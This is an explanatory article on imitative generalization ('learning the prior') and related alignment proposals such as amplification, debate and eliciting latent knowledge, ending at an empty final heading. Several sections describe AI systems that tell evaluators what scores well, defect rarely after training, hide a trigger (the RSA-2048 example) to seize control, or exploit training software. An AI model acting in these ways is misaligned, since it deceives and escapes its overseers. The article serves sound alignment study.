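# Imitative generalization and learning the prior

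## Why copying human answers was thought to fall short

Imitative generalization is a proposed method for training AI systems. It aims to have people's judgments of what is plausible, rather than a neural network's built-in tendencies, determine how lessons from past data carry over to new cases. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes developed it at OpenAI. Christiano ran the company's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021) and later moved to the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to keep future AI systems in line with human interests.

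The method responds to the weaknesses of a simpler one, plain imitation, in which developers train a neural network to predict people's answers to a set of questions and then ask it new ones. Christiano's 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the version that matters for safety. A developer trains one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, using as examples only questions that people can answer reliably. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, and it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives of the two companies spent the last month in talks. The developer wants to hear about both the merger and the talks. More generally, the AI's answers should use everything it "knows", in the thin sense that it uses the information to do its job.

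### The human-level ceiling

People can label only the questions they can answer, so no training example rewards a network for reporting something it has learned that its teachers don't know. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". One person cannot do these tasks or understand enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting to see how the economy performs would answer some questions, but far too slowly for training.

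The limit is a little higher than this suggests, because developers can also train on questions where people can recognize a good answer but not produce one, or where an experiment could settle the answer. Such questions still seem unlikely to cover everything a large network learns from its raw training data.

Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, called information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information would also supply this information correctly. All other information is inaccessible. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say may need a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but have no way to put that representation into words. Similarly, people can check the figure on a bank statement and whether an argument convinces them, but they may be unable to check how much money a person really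 has or whether the argument is correct.

Christiano expected the gap to matter because people who rely only on accessible measures would lose out to AI systems that exploit what those measures miss. He compared these people to a company that makes every decision using A/B tests of easily measured quantities. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither.

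### Distribution shift and the network's own prior

Plain imitation has another weakness that would remain even if every label were perfect. The model is trained only on answerable questions, which differ from the questions of real interest. Researchers call such a mismatch between training cases and later cases a distribution shift. In Christiano's example, the labelled data D contains forecasts from the last few years, and the new, unlabelled data D′ contains questions about the years to come. Many rules fit D equally well but disagree about D′, so D is not enough to determine which rule is right.

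The choice among hypotheses that fit the data equally well depends on a prior, which in statistics states how plausible each hypothesis is before anyone looks at the data. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its training procedure reaches some solutions more readily than others that fit just as well. Machine learning researchers call this tendency an inductive bias, and it serves as a prior. *Learning the prior* (2020) points out that the bias depends on details of the procedure. Training may favour the solution with the smallest weights, the one that is easiest to reach by small corrections, or the one that best survives the random disabling of parts of the network. None of these is close to what a careful person would believe after studying D. For example, a network that has seen huskies only on snow may learn to detect snow instead of huskies.

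Christiano argued in 2020 that a poor prior is a safety problem. The danger is not obvious, because careful and careless developers both use neural networks and a poor prior might only slow everyone down. His argument relies on what theorists call universal priors.

A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c greater than zero such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for every sequence of data x. Taking logarithms shows that P's total prediction error exceeds Q's by less than log(1/c) on any sequence, however long. Given enough data, any two universal priors therefore lead to the same conclusions, but on finite data the constant can matter a great deal. If c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, P's total error may exceed Q's by up to 1,000 bits, which is negligible over a billion observations but large over a few hundred.

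The next premise is that a good hypothesis can enter a universal prior by an indirect route. The best-known universal prior, Solomonoff's, generates data by running a randomly drawn program, and shorter programs are more likely to be drawn. In a clumsy programming language where every character must appear ten times, a program with n useful characters has length 10n. But a random draw might begin with an interpreter for a better language, with k useful characters, and continue in that language without the repetition. The total length is then 10k + n, which is less than 10n as soon as the program is somewhat longer than the interpreter. The clumsy prior therefore ends up making its predictions through a better prior inside it.

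Christiano then claimed that the thing inside could be an agent. Drawing programs at random is a poor way to guess what the world is like. A reasoner with time to think could do better before seeing any data, for instance by keeping only hypotheses that explain why it exists and under which its choices matter. If such a reasoner takes few bits to specify compared with the improbability of the data, the universal prior will give more weight to "an agent that is trying to predict this" than to a direct description of the world.

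Predictions about new cases then depend on the agent. Its notion of a good prediction may not extend to the harder questions people care about, or its goal may have nothing to do with prediction. Many goals give an agent reason to predict well only while somebody is checking. Christiano thought it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice, but regarded both as huge obstacles in theory. The proposed remedy was to give the system the right prior from the start, so that no agent inside it could gain an advantage by having a better one.

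*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* disputes the step at which agents take over. It argues that reasoners who live inside a program and want to steer its output must know which feature of their world the program prints, and that because they can't find out, their guesses can do no better than the odds already built into the prior. Christiano answered that they need not bet on one feature. They could influence many at once and ignore those beyond anyone's control, and the program would still be more likely to output one of the features they influenced than the readings of one arbitrary camera. Both arguments concern an ideal procedure that no computer can run. The weakest step is Christiano's belief that the same points hold for neural networks, which he supported only with informal argument.

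### Honest answers and answers that score well

The worry does not depend on universal priors. *Inaccessible Information* describes two policies by which a network could learn to do well on its training questions. Under the intended policy, it answers by putting its own picture of the world into words. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer will score well with the human judge. The two policies look alike on questions that people can check. But if a network bought a stock because of a merger and is asked why, it would report the merger under the intended policy, while under the instrumental policy it might cite strong earnings if the judge would find that believable.

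Christiano saw several reasons to fear that training would produce the instrumental policy. Human answers contain predictable errors, and a network that reproduces them scores better than an honest one. A network that already models people can use that model to predict their answers, whereas to report honestly it must also learn to turn its internal representations into language. A commenter on the 2021 post added that a true answer can be worded in many ways, so matching the wording a person would choose requires a fair model of how that person thinks. In reply, Christiano proposed giving up exact imitation and penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another.

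Some considerations favour honest answering over the instrumental policy. The instrumental policy takes more computation, since the network must first work out what is true and then what to say. Christiano noted this but did not see how to make training favour policies that use less computation without losing performance. In his experience, many optimists among machine learning researchers expect some training strategy to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. "Answer honestly, as well as you can" may be natural to learn, and simpler than a model of the judge.

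Nobody had the evidence to settle the question. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano sketched a training process meant to remove the bias towards predicting what people would say, but he soon concluded that it had probably failed. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* called for experiments on whether models that answer honestly when people can check their answers also do so when people can't. Christiano knew of no one who planned to run them.

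In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues put part of the dispute into mathematical form in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Eliciting latent knowledge is the name that Christiano and two co-authors gave in 2021 to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and as honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model of the world. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call in good faith is honest without being truthful. For a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, the honest answer is also the truthful one, so rewarding truthful answers looks like a way to get honest ones.

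Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to anticipate, every AI that earns the maximum reward is dishonest, because it simulates the evaluator, mistakes included. Their impossibility theorem covers the easier case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a rule that rewards the true answer and a rule that rewards the evaluator's answer give the same rewards throughout training. An AI that always aims for the evaluator's answer therefore earns the maximum reward in training, and departs from the truth only where the evaluator errs. In their example, an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels, and later meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

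The theorem applies only to training strategies that are indifferent between all AIs that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could return any of them. It shows that training *may* return the simulator, but not how likely this is. Optimists argue that training is not indifferent, because its inductive bias favours honesty. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty from correct feedback alone, but does not advance the question of bias beyond where it stood in 2021. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they consider only questions about the value of a variable. An AI with alien concepts would make the problem harder, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a human concept.

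The proof does not rule out every approach. Developers could select a network based on something other than its behaviour, for example by inspecting its internals. They could also try to reduce the range of cases the evaluator gets wrong, as amplification and debate attempt to do.

### Amplification, debate and the origin of the proposals

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the current AI answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers train the AI to predict what this team produces, then repeat the process with the improved AI, so that the team stays slightly more capable than the AI it is training. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions,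 while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real questions.

In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers in short statements and a person judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth, so that a judge could settle questions too hard to judge directly. In their first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a smaller gain for human judges, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and no comparable gain in most settings when a weaker language model judged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*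 (2026) is more favourable to AI judges on a narrower task, scoring an answer already proposed. It also cites 2025 work in which oversight by debate, like every other method tested, succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

In June 2020, Christiano doubted that either method could be enough alone. Some knowledge has no justification that a person could follow step by step. It consists of many intuitions with a good track record over an enormous dataset, and neither a chain of subquestions nor an exchange of arguments will recover it unless somebody goes back through the data each time.

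Christiano published *Learning the prior* on 5 July 2020, a month after *Inaccessible Information*. He proposed searching for a body of background knowledge that people find plausible and that explains D well, then having people use it to label cases from D′. Amplification or debate would let that body of knowledge grow beyond what anyone could read. Christiano was excited about the idea, but wrote that the post was not "anywhere close to a convincing argument for feasibility". Barnes published a simplified account in early 2021, drawing on work with Christiano at OpenAI. It left out amplification, introduced the name imitative generalization, and presented the scheme as a research proposal with serious open questions.

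## The training scheme step by step, and what it guarantees

Christiano built the scheme up from two easier cases. In the first, D and D′ are both small and human-level forecasts are good enough. This needs no machine learning, because a person can read all of D, learn from it and make a forecast for each example in D′.

In the second case, D′ is too large for people to get through, but they can still read D, or at least the small part relevant to each new case. Developers pay people to forecast a random sample of cases from D′, train a network to predict those forecasts, and use the network for the rest. Because the sample is random, the training cases and later cases are IID (independent and identically distributed). People now generalize from D to D′, whereas plain imitation relied on the network's prior for that step.

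One commenter asked whether this only moves the problem back a step, since the network that predicts the forecasts still has a strange prior. Christiano answered that people can label as many random cases from D′ as the network needs, and that neural networks do well under those conditions. Another commenter pointed out that two networks with different designs, trained on the same forecasts, would still disagree on some cases, so some of the network's bias must remain. Christiano explained that when he wrote that the generalization now came "entirely from human beliefs", he meant only generalization from one distribution to another.

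### When D is too large to read

Suppose D contains billions of examples and a person has time for a few pages. Christiano's answer was to search for the few pages that would help most. A candidate z might contain some explicit forecasting models, a few background assumptions and guesses at a range of quantities. The search looks for the z with the highest value of

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

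where the sum runs over every question x and known answer y in D. Prior(z) is the prior probability that a person gives to z. P(y | x, z) is the likelihood, the probability that a person would give to the answer y after taking z on faith. Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, so they are zero at best, and a z that makes the known answers look surprising gets a large negative score.

The formula divides the work between people and the computer. People judge how plausible z is in itself and what it implies about a single case, so they never have to consider more than one item of data at a time. The computer adds up the results over all of D and searches for a better z, which people can't do.

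Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that the network trained to approximate people's likelihood judgments might learn the facts in D itself, making z unnecessary. Christiano replied that this wouldn't improve the network's training score, because its target is the person's forecast given z, not the true answer. If a person given a useless z would guess wrongly, the network has to guess wrongly too. Anything learned from D therefore has to go into z, where people can see it. This also distinguishes the scheme from the simpler idea of training a network to give answers with sensible-sounding explanations. Such explanations need not match the reasoning behind the answers, whereas z scores well only if it helps people predict.

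### Barnes's procedure

Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) turns this into a procedure with three networks:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates z are, and the first network learns to predict their judgments.
2. People judge how plausible an answer is to a question from D, assuming that a given z is true. The second network learns to predict these judgments.
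3. A search uses the two networks to score candidates and looks for the best one, z*.
4. As the search moves towards new candidates, people judge those as well, and developers retrain both networks on the fresh judgments.
5. People use z* to label a sample of D′, and the third network learns to predict their labels. This network is the finished product.

Without the fourth step, the search would soon reach candidates unlike any that people had judged, and the networks' scores for them would depend on the networks' own priors, which is the problem the scheme was meant to remove. Because the search looks for the highest score, it would also tend to find candidates that the networks overrate. Refreshing the judgments means the networks score candidates similar to those people have judged, and Christiano noted that they need to be accurate only near the current z. For the same reason, he insisted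 that developers should never train a likelihood network on D alone and then run it on D′. They can train a separate network for each, or one network on cases from both.

People would struggle to supply the numbers in the formula. For example, nobody can say whether a page of instructions has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and Barnes thought it unreasonable to ask. Instead, people compare two candidates, or two cases under the same candidate, and developers fit the networks to these comparisons. Researchers were already using this technique to train language models on human preferences. Christiano suggested asking for the ratio Prior(z)/Prior(z′), which is enough to tell which candidate ranks higher.

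The size of the ratio still matters, because the search weighs the prior against the data. Researchers usually estimate the ratio from how often judges prefer one option to the other. If every judge picks the same one, we can't tell from their choices whether the ratio is a hundred to one or a million to one.

### Huskies on snow and huskies on grass

Barnes's main example is classifying dogs by breed. The human labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in D happens to be on snow, while some in D′ are on grass. Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling pictures.

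As an example with invented numbers, suppose D contains twenty pictures of huskies. One possible instruction is to label a picture "husky" if it shows a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and another is to do so if it contains a lot of snow. A person following either instruction would give each correct label a probability of 0.95. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.051, so the twenty pictures contribute about −1.03 to each instruction's score, and the data don't favor either one.

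The prior distinguishes the two descriptions. People who know roughly how animals and categories work might give the wolf-like description a prior of 0.01 and the snowy one 0.00001. The totals are then −5.63 and −12.54, so the search picks the wolf-like description. A person given that description labels a husky on grass correctly, and the final network learns from that label. A network trained directly on D might have learned to rely on snow instead.

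Suppose that people had the prior backwards and found the snowy description a thousand times more plausible. With only the twenty snowy pictures, the search would pick the wrong instructions. But suppose D also contained some huskies on grass, to which the wolf-like description gives 0.95 and the snowy one 0.05. Each of these pictures multiplies the odds in favour of the wolf-like description by 19. Two multiply the odds by 361, which is not enough to overturn a prior of 1,000 to 1, but three multiply them by 6,859, which is enough.

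A few informative cases in D can therefore correct a bad human prior. The prior determines the result only where D contains no such cases, but the scheme was designed for those situations, and a human mistake there would directly affect the labels for D′.

Barnes acknowledged that the example is unrealistic, since anyone who needed to label dogs would give the labellers a guidebook or let them study D. The scheme is worth using only if no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to learn from a few examples. It also assumes that networks can imitate human judgments well when they have plenty of IID examples. With weaker networks, the results would depend on both human and machine abilities.

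### The link to Bayes' rule

By Bayes' rule, the probability of z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(z) times the probability of D given z. If the answers in D are independent once z is fixed, the logarithm of this product is exactly Christiano's objective. So z* is the candidate that a person would find most probable if they could study all of D. Statisticians call this a maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate.

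If the search produced only the single best account of the data, people relying on it would forecast as though they had ruled out the alternatives, even if that account had a probability of 60% and its rival had 40%. In Filan's interview, Barnes said that the search is meant to find the best distribution, not a point estimate. Christiano likewise wanted z to express uncertainty. For example, z could include a statement that each infected person goes on to infect between 2 and 3 people on average, with every value in that range equally likely.

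Once z is a distribution over hypotheses h, the prior term has to change. Christiano replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The standard formula is

Σ E_z[log P(y | x, h)] − KL(z ‖ prior)

where E_z is an average over hypotheses, weighted by z. A little algebra shows that this equals log P(D) − KL(z ‖ posterior), the posterior being what Bayes' rule gives after all of D. The first term does not depend on z, and the second is smallest when z and the posterior are the same. Maximizing the formula therefore gives exactly the Bayesian answer.

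Barnes's appendix makes the same connection but adds the KL term, which the standard formula subtracts. As written, this would reward z for being further from the prior, so the plus sign is presumably a mistake.

Another condition for an exact match is that the data term averages the logarithms of the probabilities, as above. A person who is told that z is uncertain and asked how likely an answer is will naturally average the probabilities themselves, and the logarithm of that average is a different quantity.

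The difference can be large. Suppose, in another invented case, that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, the two hypotheses start out equally plausible, and 100 tosses give 60 heads. Bayes' rule makes the first hypothesis more probable by a factor of 9²⁰, so it is practically certain. If people average the probabilities toss by toss, the best z puts only about 62% on the first hypothesis, because that mixture predicts heads about 60% of the time. The mixture predicts the tosses better, since neither hypothesis fits the coin, but it is not what Bayes' rule prescribes. Averaging is correct when people label D′, so they would have to answer slightly different questions about the two datasets, whereas Barnes's account uses the same likelihood for both.

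### Average quality and rare failures

Random sampling from D′ lets developers fairly estimate how well the final network does on the questions they care about, which plain imitation does not. They can hold some of the human labels out of training and compare the network's answers with them. Barnes pointed out to Filan that people can check any of the network's answers on D′ this way.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought this ability to check answers was the scheme's real advantage and called it verifiability. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that checking answers at random is just the IID argument applied to the checked and unchecked answers. They agreed that random checking supports only a claim about average behaviour.

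In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why an average might not be enough. Suppose a network trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. The chance of no catastrophic answer in training is (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ, or about 90% when N is large, and the chance of at least one in the 10N later answers is about 63%. So the network has a 57% chance of causing a catastrophe only after training. Hubinger agreed that with finite data, training could still produce a deceptive model that defects some of the time.

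If N random checks find no failures, developers can rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above roughly 3/N, so halving this bound takes twice as many checks. A rate just below 3/N would still produce about thirty failures over 10N uses.

Christiano accepted the objection but thought it belonged to a different problem. Without the scheme, he argued, developers are not "even in the game", because they can't tell good behaviour from bad on the questions that matter, so even a perfect method for finding rare failures wouldn't help them. The scheme was meant to supply that knowledge and leave "only a robustness problem", which some extension of adversarial training might solve. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a network fail and then train it on them. Christiano had also suggested inspecting the network's internals and looking for mathematical proofs that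 no bad input exists, but he considered all three approaches very difficult.

This seems a fair division of the problem, though it makes the guarantee much weaker than the phrase "entirely from human beliefs" suggests. How useful an average-case guarantee is depends on how much harm one bad answer can do. According to Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*, such a guarantee would be enough if no small number of decisions mattered much and developers could retrain the system before the harm built up.

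More precisely, let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss relative to an aligned system within a constant multiple of ρk√T. If T grows a hundredfold, the permitted loss grows only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision shrinks. But the bound is useless if a single decision can destroy everything of value, because ρ is then as large as everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for well-behaved (convex) training problems, but Christiano had only an informal argument for neural networks.

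Later research has tried to measure failures that don't show up in averages. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* begins with much the same complaint as Kokotajlo's. It adds that existing methods search for specific inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, and that there may be far too many possible inputs to search.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a test set is to produce a given bad behaviour, then extrapolates statistically to the much larger number of queries in actual use. This could in principle detect the danger in Kokotajlo's network, which has a small probability of disaster on every question, even if no disaster occurs during testing. However, the forecasts assume that the queries in actual use are of the same kind as those in the test set.

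*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training the model itself so that such forecasts become more accurate. Developers randomly split a set of tasks into a small group, which they use to forecast the worst case, and a large group that stands in for deployment. They then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's errors on the large group, but only through changes that lower a task's risk score. Because the split is random, both groups come from the same pool. These methods could strengthen the IID guarantee, but it would still depend on a shared pool.

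### Failures that sampling cannot reach

Kokotajlo's network fails at random. Shah described one that would be harder to catch because it fails only when it receives a particular signal. Suppose z* contains a simple formula for the growth of an epidemic. The final network applies the formula correctly unless its input shows that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. When the input contains the factors, the network forecasts a billion cases and takes control while everyone is hiding at home. Developers who cannot factor the number cannot put the signal into a training example. The network would therefore pass every training case and every check, even if all of them were drawn at random from the available pool.

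Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, meaning that training rewards the right behaviour but produces a system with some other goal. Shah thought that imitative generalization gives a network an incentive to generalize as people do but doesn't ensure that it will. The network might pursue power and imitate people only as a means to that end. He also suggested that a good solution to inner alignment might deal with unsafe priors as a side effect, in which case developers might not need the scheme.

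Becker-Kahn, who explained the scheme in detail, reached a similar verdict and had seen no strong argument against it. Real data does not come from an abstract distribution, and a network may learn to track time or detect when nobody can modify it any longer. Christiano conceded part of this in 2020, writing that in the real world the distribution will change between training and use. He classed that, too, as the ordinary robustness problem.

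Another worry is that the scheme uses neural networks to predict people's judgments and to guide the search for z*, even though it was meant to keep out the hidden agents that a neural network's prior might favour. One commenter, Chantiel, asked how anyone could learn a safe prior by starting from one that might be malign. An agent able to influence the search would have reason to choose a z that looked harmless but led to disaster later. Another commenter, Ofer, noted that such an agent might act before deployment by exploiting a software flaw in the computer that runs the training.

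The design offers some protection against Chantiel's scenario. Nothing happens to z except that people read it and use it to make predictions, so a corrupted z would have to seem plausible to them, explain D well and still mislead them about D′. That would be hard for a few pages of text, but much easier if z is too large to read or the people judging it need AI help. The design doesn't protect against Ofer's scenario, in which the agent attacks the machinery around the scheme.

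Viktoria Malyasova raised a more ordinary failure. Image classifiers often mislabel adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see nothing odd. Malyasova asked whether a classifier would still be vulnerable to them if developers split an image dataset at random into D and D′ and trained it by Christiano's method. Christiano said yes. The final network imitates human judgments, as do existing image classifiers, which learn from human labels and fail for the same reason. A person holding z* would label the altered picture correctly, but the final network labels pictures without that person's help.

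## How to write down knowledge that exceeds what a person can read

Christiano admitted that if z were only a few pages of background knowledge, the scheme's forecasts would be "human-level" in a fairly restrictive sense, and worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D. Developers would be tempted to train a network directly on D instead. He therefore wanted the scheme to be competitive, meaning that it should forecast at least as well as that network on cases like those in D, and that finding z* should be nearly as easy as training the network.

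Christiano saw several reasons why the scheme might be harder than ordinary training. The search for z may be more difficult. The network also has more to learn, because it must predict people's answers under any given z, and developers have to improve z and the network together. Christiano regarded these as open but ordinary machine learning problems. He wrote that if anything like the scheme ever worked, the researchers who solved them would deserve the credit.

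Barnes considered the form of z the core difficulty. z has to be able to hold everything a network could learn and be easy to search over, but people also have to understand it.

### Long text

The simplest z is a long document in ordinary language, which people read before they label anything. But such a document is hard to search for. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which means calculating how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusting all the weights to reduce it. They can't do this with text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

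Christiano's remedy was to train a network to imitate how people search for hypotheses, which they do by writing candidate documents or suggesting changes to the current one. The network turns a short list of numbers into a document, so the search can adjust the numbers instead of the words. In the dog example, labellers would suggest what each breed might look like, and the network would learn to make similar suggestions. This approach depends on the imitation being easy to learn compared with the rest of the training, and on searching over the numbers being easier than the corresponding search over neural networks. Christiano found both conditions plausible but offered no evidence for them.

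Something similar works on a small scale. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses a language model to propose hypotheses in words, then weights them by a prior and a likelihood. With a prior estimated from human data, the method predicted people's judgments about concepts involving numbers and sets. But the paper models how people learn simple concepts from a few examples, which is far from searching for a document that sums up billions of cases.

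Even a perfect search would fail if words couldn't express the knowledge efficiently. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* points out that explaining how to recognize a dog breed is probably much harder than showing examples. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it is less clear what would help with protein folding. Barnes told Filan that putting everything in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, into text would be "horribly inefficient", and that people would have no idea what was going on.

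### A library consulted through debate

If z is too long for a person to read, AI systems can help people use it. Christiano imagined z as a library of books containing facts and rules of thumb. Two AI systems debate what to predict about a new case, assuming everything in the library is true, and each cites the short passages that support its answer. The judge needs to understand almost nothing else in the library. With amplification, copies of the AI each handle one part of the library and pass on what matters.

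Becker-Kahn's *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting somebody use Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. The answers would be much better than unaided ones, but human judgment would still shape them.

In the interview with Filan, Barnes argues for z on the grounds that it saves repeated work. Amplification and debate were already meant to go beyond human level, so z might otherwise seem to add capability but no safety. Suppose two debaters disagree about a physics problem. One claims that reasoning from the conservation of energy usually works better than adding up forces, and the other claims the reverse. Each can support the claim only with a track record, so the debate would have to go back through the past problems every time such a question came up. Imitative generalization makes one pass over the data, and later debates can cite the result. In practice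 the search may need many passes, but developers run it once rather than for every question.

This also matters for safety, because developers who can't reread D for every question must either do without some answers or trust the AI's answers without checking them. With z, people can get trustworthy answers to more questions.

In a comment on Christiano's post, jon_crescent asked why amplification couldn't simply use D as an extra input. Christiano replied that amplification would still have to work out what to do with D, at least as well as ordinary training does and without creating new alignment problems. He acknowledged that the original post was vague about this.

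### A model that writes the library on request

The library might run to trillions of words, too many to write out. Christiano therefore proposed training a model to produce any part of it on request. In the simplest version, the model receives a number i and returns the i-th word. He doubted that this would work and preferred a tree. The model explains a complex object in terms of slightly simpler ones, then explains those in the same way, until it reaches pieces that a person can read. It then has to explain only one step at a time.

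To search over libraries, developers would give the model a second input, a compact numerical code. Changing the code changes the whole library. Developers would use amplification to train the model to imitate how a superhuman researcher might explore possible libraries. The networks that estimate the prior and the likelihood would also work from the code and retrieve passages as needed.

The search then returns a code that people can't read. They see only what the model writes out from it, a little at a time, so the library could contain passages that play no part on D but affect the answers on D′. Christiano answered that the system judging the library's plausibility can look anywhere in it, and has an incentive to find such passages because material that does nothing on D makes the library needlessly complex. But he added that this check might happen only implicitly, somewhere in an exponentially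 large tree of questions.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

The library is useful only if debate or amplification gives reliable answers about a text that nobody can read in full. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, in their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might limit amplification as well.

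For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To win, the honest debater must identify a false one, which is as hard as factoring x.

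The debaters could avoid this by writing out every step in a form that people can check. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long to produce, even when the version an AI can check is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last round. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimator's probabilities are.

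Suppose exactly one of the q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 1/q, and the prover gains very little. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 1/q².

However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by assigning low probabilities to many subclaims. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable and it can answer the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion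 needs every one of 50 steps to be right, ρ is 50.

The paper's July 2026 revision corrects the earlier definition of stability and an error in the main theorem. The estimator's computation grows in proportion to 2³ᵠ, a factor of about a billion when q is 10, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities with random checks. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. If the first debater falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, at least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it must be wrongly listed. Checking one paper from that list at random therefore has at least a one in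 four chance of finding a false subclaim.

With d levels of subclaims, the chance of exposing the lie in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. For five levels and a ρ of 4, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would expose it with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, an exhaustive check would cover about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level.

The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier protocol protects against a dishonest prover only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only returns answers.

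Both papers concern debate in general, so applying them to imitative generalization is an extrapolation. They seem most helpful for the kind of knowledge that z was meant to hold. For example, the claim "energy methods usually work better" depends on a count over many problems, and it is stable if the margin is wide. The papers would help less with long derivations from the library, or with the claim that everything in the library is true, since one false statement is enough to refute that claim.

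### A network with labelled parts

Barnes instead proposed making z a neural network plus notes on what its parts do. One note might be that neuron 327 detects dog ears, and another that the final neuron detects huskies. Developers would start with a network trained on D, then adjust its weights and the notes together to get the best score. To label a picture, a person runs the network, assumes the notes are correct, and looks at which parts respond. If the parts for a fluffy coat, pointy ears and a tail are active, the picture probably shows a husky.

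Unlike text, a labelled network can leave some of the computation as a black box. Barnes imagined a blind person labelling the pictures. Written instructions would have to explain how to calculate edges and shapes from individual pixels, but with a labelled network the person would only need to know which detectors had responded.

The notes may be wrong, however. If the network has a part that detects snow and the notes call it a husky detector, a person relying on them will label every husky in D correctly, because all those huskies are on snow. The data can expose only mistakes that lead to wrong answers on D. For example, if the notes described parts that distinguish boats from aeroplanes as detectors for pointy and floppy ears, people would get the dogs wrong.

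The prior has to catch the other mistakes. People who saw that a snow detector could trigger the husky detector without any contribution from ears, tail or coat would find this implausible and give z a low score. But if the notes called the snow detector a "white fur detector", its connection to huskies would look sensible, and people would have to examine the parts that feed into it to discover the mistake. It is unclear how far down they would have to go in a large network, or whether they would recognize what they found there.

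This version of the scheme resembles Microscope AI, an idea of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In Microscope AI, researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of using the network. This avoids deploying anything like an agent and lets people inspect the knowledge before relying on it. Microscope AI extracts understandable knowledge from a finished network, while imitative generalization searches for such knowledge directly. Both require that the network's knowledge can be expressed in a form people can understand.

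Barnes saw some encouragement in OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualizations of the neurons in several image networks. The team that built it learned a lot about dog breeds from it. But people already have most of the relevant concepts in vision.

### "Trust this network"

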